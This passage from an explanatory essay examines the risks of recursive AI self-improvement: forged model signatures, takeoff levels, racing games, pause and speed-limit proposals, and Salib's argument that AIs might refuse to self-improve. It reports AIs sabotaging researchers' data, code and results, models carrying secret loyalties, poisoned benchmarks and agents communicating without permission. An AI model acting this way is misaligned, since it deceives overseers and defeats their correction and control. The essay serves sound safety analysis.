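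An AI company could respond faster than the web as a whole, because it controls its own computers and can update them together. But a fast repair might not be enough, because an intruder who got in four days earlier could have altered some training data and left. The repair would close the gap but leave the altered data in place, and the next model would still learn from it.

### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

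The second event concerned mathematics rather than faulty code. In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses have always existed. They do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which should withstand future quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

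This looks like a success for the defenders. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and gave other organisations a reason to replace the affected methods before attacks become practical. They also argue that laboratories outside the US are doing such research too, so avoiding it would not stop an adversary from finding the same weaknesses.

However, outsiders can't tell how much time the defenders have. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or disclosed whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely. The companies also haven't revealed their methods, the exact dates of discovery, whether they found the same weaknesses, or how much computing power an attack would need. There are good reasons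 for this secrecy, since details could help attackers, but other organisations have to prepare without knowing whether the risk is remote or urgent.

Official advice supports acting quickly but doesn't explain why. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods it does not approve, including some widely used to secure websites and sign software. The agency did not claim that anyone had broken these methods, but it warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

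For a self-improving AI, forgery may matter more than eavesdropping. People can use digital signatures to check that the training code, data and finished model are the ones they approved. If the undisclosed weaknesses affect signatures and an attack becomes practical, somebody could replace an approved model with a corrupted one that passes the same check. A safety argument that relied on those signatures would have been unsound from the start, even if everyone had followed the plan. The same discovery could also hurt some attackers, because the signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues stay hidden only while signatures are hard to forge.

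The new standards may themselves need replacing. Johnson reports that separate research by Anthropic found theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, though not serious enough to abandon them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the measure of readiness is the ability to change algorithms rather than faith in any one of them. A company that keeps old models to return to would need to sign them again under each new standard while the old signatures were still reliable. If somebody had already replaced a model, a new signature would only certify the replacement.

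## How much assurance is enough before a system builds its successor

AI companies have to decide whether to let a system build its successor before anyone can prove that it is safe or rule out sabotage. In October 2026, a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to list the conditions under which going ahead would make sense. Conitzer, who took part, reports that one member dropped out at the start because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, some as concrete as reducing weaknesses in computer security and others as broad as understanding how to align more advanced AI with what is good for people. One condition, which Conitzer does not think was a joke, was that the AI must not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

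Conitzer suspects that the conditions varied so much because the members had different outcomes in mind. Self-improvement might fizzle out and leave people with slightly better AI. If it takes off, Conitzer distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What people can understand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily than today's AI, but reaches the physical world only through existing connections, such as automated laboratories | Its reasoning |
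| 2 | Acts in the physical world on its own, for example by running robot factories and building new ones | Its reasoning |
| 3 | Changes the world according to ideas that people do not have | Too little to give useful feedback, even if the AI asks for it |

Conitzer compares the last case to asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or to Turkey. Better computer security would be a sensible condition if the AI stays within the digital world, but it would hardly be enough if people could no longer follow what the AI was doing. A gate between versions would also be of little use then, because the person approving each successor would not understand it. An attacker who had planted a loyalty in such a system would have the same trouble checking that it still served them.

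Conitzer is not sure how anyone would argue that one level is more likely than another, or whether anyone has thought about it much. Anthropic seems to expect something modest. It argues in its June essay that self-improvement alone would not immediately change industry, society or markets, partly because no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Conitzer wants people to be clearer about the possible outcomes before they settle on conditions, and argues that nobody can call self-improvement safe while its risks are so poorly understood.

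### Whether a rival's plans are a reason to start

People who favour going ahead often argue that a rival will do it anyway. Conitzer examines this argument with a game between two players, such as companies or countries, who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, and each process causes expected damage of r to both players. The table shows one player's payoff, first if the risks of two processes add up and then if two processes are no riskier than one.

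| Case | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up | 1 − 2r | 1 − r | −r | 0 |
| r = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| r = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| r = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| Risks do not add up | 1 − r | 1 − r | −r | 0 |
| r = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the risks add up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the rival does. If r is 1/4, both players start and both gain. If r is 3/4, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by starting but both end up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if both held back. The rival probably will start, but each player would want to start even if the rival were certain to hold back. A promise to hold back is therefore worth little unless somebody can enforce it.

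If r is 3/2, starting leaves a player worse off by 1/2 in every case. A rival who starts does harm, but a player who joins in suffers more, so the argument about the rival fails here.

The risks would not add up if, for example, every such process ended in disaster or none did. With r at 3/2, a player whose rival has already started should join in, because the damage will happen anyway and joining at least brings the benefit. But if the rival holds back, the player should too. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. It has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither player can gain by changing its decision alone. In one both players start, and in the other neither does. The argument for starting because the rival will is sound only if the rival really will start, and the rival may be reasoning the same way. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who is confident that the other will hold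 back has no reason to cheat.

Conitzer illustrates this with two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well too, since a flammable house will burn down either way. It would be foolish for both to light them, but they might if they had burned tiny candles for years and the shops then sold only large ones. AI companies may likewise expect one another to press ahead because they always have, even though the next step is far more dangerous.

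Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. To extend the game, suppose that a second process adds only a share a of the first one's risk. Joining a rival who has already started then changes a player's result by

1 − ar

When r is 3/2, joining is worthwhile if a is below two-thirds. Companies that use similar methods probably share many design errors, so a second process may add little risk of that kind. The risks of sabotage are more likely to add up, because someone who corrupts one company's system has not necessarily corrupted the other's. The argument about the rival is therefore weaker when the main danger comes from attackers, unless both companies rely on the same corrupted supplier or data.

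The game leaves out a loss that governments worry about: falling behind a rival who succeeds. If a player loses a further c when only the rival starts, joining is better whenever 1 + c is greater than ar. With r at 3/2 and risks that add up fully, any c above 1/2 turns the game back into a Stag Hunt. This is probably the best version of the argument for going ahead, but it still gives no reason to start if the rival can be persuaded not to. The game also leaves out everyone else, and if most of the damage falls on people who have no say, the players will use too low a value for r.

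Nobody can estimate r precisely enough to know which game is being played. Suppose the harm from a disaster would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit. Then r is 3/4 if the chance of disaster is 0.075%, and 3/2 if it is 0.15%. By the rule of three, it would take about 4,000 independent trials without a disaster to show that the chance is below 0.075%, and a disaster during those trials might be unrecoverable.

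### Thresholds, waiting periods and a stop

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has an $875,000 grant to work on the problem that Conitzer's group could not solve. The institute began by observing that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* plans to work with AI companies, evaluators and government bodies to develop risk thresholds and procedures for monitoring systems and raising the alarm. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish true recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

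One possible threshold is the point where people are no longer involved. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a process that runs without human involvement. A company could avoid crossing that threshold by having someone approve each change, even if that person couldn't properly judge it.

Anthropic wants the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, so that alignment research and society can catch up. The company expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as a player should in a Stag Hunt. It worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could grow more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

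A credible pause would need well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and an agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Each company would also have to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Countries took decades to build verification systems for weapons treaties. A single company could pause at once, though Anthropic thinks this would mostly change which company led.

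In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed something less than a pause, writing that self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all" (Amodei, 2026). He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In the essay, he also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

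Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. He proposes a law that would include risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. The company has also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it is moving more than 100 employees to safety work.

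The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, or 12 to 18 months over six generations. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because the company could continue its research with the previous model while it waited.

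A short wait could still be useful if testers found serious faults in that time. But METR needed 11 weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and at OpenAI about six weeks passed between the first signs of agents communicating without permission and the attack on Hugging Face.

Others want Anthropic to stop. In November 2026, as the company was about to sell shares to the public, several Nobel laureates, a co-founder of xAI, the psychologist Steven Pinker and others signed a statement urging people to "reject its reckless bid for technological dominance". The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports the statement, which two of the institute's co-founders also signed. One of them, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and press for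 a law that makes its competitors do the same.

The institute draws on Anthropic's own words. The company's share-sale filing warned that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work, has estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. If all of that risk came from starting recursive self-improvement, r would be above 1 unless the benefit was worth at least a tenth of the harm from human extinction. Aguirre's demand does not specify how much evidence would be enough to resume.

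The table compares the proposals by the kind of fault they would protect against. Its last two columns contain inferences from what each measure would do.

| Proposal | Design errors | Deliberate corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds (Institute for Security and Technology) | Yes, if the signs appear before serious harm | Partly, since monitoring might reveal a system tampering with its successor |
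| A verified pause (Anthropic) | Yes, by giving researchers more time | It guards against a developer that cheats on the pause, but not against someone who corrupts a model |
| A 14-day wait (Anthropic) | Only faults that testers can find quickly | Very little, because a hidden trigger can stay unused |
| Outside evaluators inside the company (Amodei) | Yes | Partly, because leaders would find it harder to hide a change, though each evaluator's account is another way in |
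| An immediate stop and a binding law (Aguirre) | Yes, while everyone obeys | It stops corruption from spreading to new successors, but leaves it in existing models |

These proposals mostly address design errors. A capability threshold is a reasonable way to handle those, since a mistake in a weak system usually does limited harm. But an attacker can act long before a system reaches the threshold. Poisoned text or an altered benchmark could already be part of the process when closer checks begin, so records of where data came from have to start earlier. Attackers can also learn from a published threshold when the checks will get stricter. A pause gives them time to study systems that have stopped changing, although defenders can use the same time to audit those systems.

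### Doubts about the danger and the motives

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls recursive self-improvement a speculative concept and places the excitement about it in the context of an investment boom. Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's estimate of the company's acceleration, and that the estimate came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

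Critics had questioned Anthropic's motives in June, when it first proposed the option to pause. Outlook Business quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, accusing the company of racing ahead while asking the government to "save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus argued that the company did not intend to pause and was preparing for its share sale.

These are good reasons to ask for outside evidence, but a company with selfish motives for issuing a warning may still be right. Conitzer, who also advises some scepticism, tried a small test as an ordinary user. After a single request, an AI trained a language model from scratch. When he asked for a better one, it tried many improvements with some success. The test shows that AI can carry out the steps, but the result was far weaker than the AI that made it, so the test doesn't show that AI can build something better than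 itself.

If the sceptics are right that self-improvement will fizzle out, waiting for more assurance would delay little progress, though broad rules could still hold up useful research unrelated to self-improvement. The sceptics' view is also less reassuring about attackers than about runaway AI, because the poisoned benchmarks that Roesner and Kohno tested corrupted ordinary coding agents within a few generations, without any intelligence explosion.

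### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) accepts that self-improvement would be dangerous but expects capable AIs to avoid it. He argues that a more capable successor threatens the AI that builds it, just as it threatens people, because it might have different goals and be better at achieving them.

Copying the original goal into the successor might not help. Salib imagines an AI that its designers rewarded for making paper clips. During training it came to value bending metal into paper clips, which usually earned the reward. If it trains a successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting clips in moulds is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would be better by the designers' standard, but it would compete with the first AI for metal. In a simple real case of this mistake,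 researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce. When they later made keys plentiful, the AI kept collecting keys it did not need.

Whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to align a successor with its own goals. Salib expects recognising the danger to come first, because most people can follow the argument but few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that recognised the danger and could improve itself, but could not yet align a successor, would wait. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment proved easier than self-improvement, AIs would not need to wait, but people would probably have solved it too.

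The best objection to Salib's argument is that people decide to build the next model and assign the work to the current one. Salib concedes that people might push AI past the human level themselves, and excludes from the argument simple tools that people use to improve AI. Today's models are more than simple tools, yet they do the work when asked. GPT-4 could already explain the danger in 2024, and much more capable models have since sped up the research that produces their successors. A model can evidently understand the argument without acting on it, perhaps because it has no lasting goal of its own that a successor would threaten.

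Salib's argument may apply better to a model with a secret loyalty, which does have such a goal. It would have reason to delay its successor until it could pass the loyalty on. Salib also suggests that AIs might try to stop people from building more capable systems by spoiling researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or producing misleading results. That might slow a dangerous race, but the company's own models would be sabotaging its work, and it could not rely on their reports about whether the next model was safe.
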